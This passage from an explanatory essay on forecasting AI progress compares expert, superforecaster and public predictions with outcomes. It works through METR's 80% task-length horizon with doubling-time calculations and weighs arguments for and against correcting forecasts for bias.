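Forecasts about the economy have erred differently, underestimating how fast companies would buy AI but getting it about right that the economy as a whole would change little. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was months old. But even tripling an up-to-date figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says the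 two companies passed $100 billion in July. He also says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by then. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it has helped less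 with work that requires judgement. A forecast about economic use therefore needs its own measure, such as revenue, hours saved or the share of tasks people hand over.

### A worked example: task length at the end of 2026

METR also publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can handle. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 80%. It indicates how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works.

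Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

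The forecast does well on the first two questions because it has a date, uses a published measure, and is about a result. The forecasters' experience hardly matters here, because experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer.

The short-range forecast fits poorly with the panel's answer to a reworded question. Asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030. The short-range forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in September 2027. For them to get there only at the end of 2030, the doubling time would have to jump to more than three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, with a doubling about every 20 months. The two medians might come from different people, and some may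 have expected a slowdown, but the long-range answer looks much too cautious beside the short-range one.

The panel's record also suggests moving the forecast up. By April 2026, FrontierMath scores had passed what most members expected for the end of that year.

The trend can show how far to move it. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

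On 20 April there were 8.4 months left in the year. The older doubling time of seven months gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. But METR (2026) had published revised estimates in January. Based on these, *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Even a slightly slower doubling time of four months gives about 6.4 hours.

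A reader could not have known in April which pace would last. Weighting the two equally, by multiplying the results and taking the square root, gives an adjusted forecast of 4.7 hours, with a range of 3.4 to 6.4. If the year ends at 6 hours, the experts' median will have been 2.6 hours too low and the adjusted forecast half that, 1.3 hours too low. For the eight-hour question, both rates point to 2027 instead of 2030.

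The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. Repeating it from the Mythos result on 8 May gives 6.7 hours at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one, with a middle value of about 9, so one model would nearly have doubled the adjusted forecast. A new record is also likely to lie above the underlying trend, so a reader who relied on it fully as the new starting point could easily forecast too high.

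In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the difference between 3.4 and 6 hours. Such an error matters little for scoring the forecast, which concerns METR's published number, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how long a job AI can do.

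Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may exaggerate how quickly models will manage longer tasks.

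Real work is even harder for AI. Naam (2026) compared projected METR horizons with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use the panel's forecast to predict employment, but it doesn't make the panel's forecast of METR's measure less accurate.

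### The case against adjusting

Any correction for bias would rest on few independent cases. The tournament, the survey for 2025 and Todd's scoring contain dozens of forecasts, but most of the surprises about AI probably come from the growth of pretrained models and the use of reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. If developments were equally likely to arrive earlier or later than forecast, two independent ones would both arrive early a quarter of the time. The rival explanations of bias don't help much either, because they imply corrections in different directions.

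Readers also can't tell how much to correct forecasts until they resolve. The 2016 expert survey scored well overall, which would have been a reason not to adjust the forecasts in the 2022 repeat, but the repeat did far worse.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, revised one of her forecasts within months. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and thought it about 60% likely to fall between 15 and 40. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the best time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

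In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. So far, Cotra's original January forecast looks closer than her March correction. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, the original was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the correction was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough, because the tasks had changed and newer models may do better before the year ends.

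The trend could also change again. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing spending and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November, when Faisal reported that task lengths were still doubling every 3.6 months. If it slows in 2027, anyone who has just adopted the faster rate will be too optimistic.

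An error in the other direction is just as possible. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders will find the estimate hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

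Some careful extrapolations have already underestimated the pace of progress. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that models working without written-out reasoning would reach a 50% horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of that trend.

These objections are strong against adding or subtracting a fixed number of years just because the forecaster is an expert. They are weaker against the adjustment to the panel's forecast, which relied on a faster trend that METR had already measured. Leaving the forecast at 3.4 hours would also have assumed a particular trend, and by April 2026 the evidence for that trend was two years old. Moving the forecast partway towards the recent pace and widening the range is a reasonable compromise, as long as the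 reader is prepared to reverse the adjustment.
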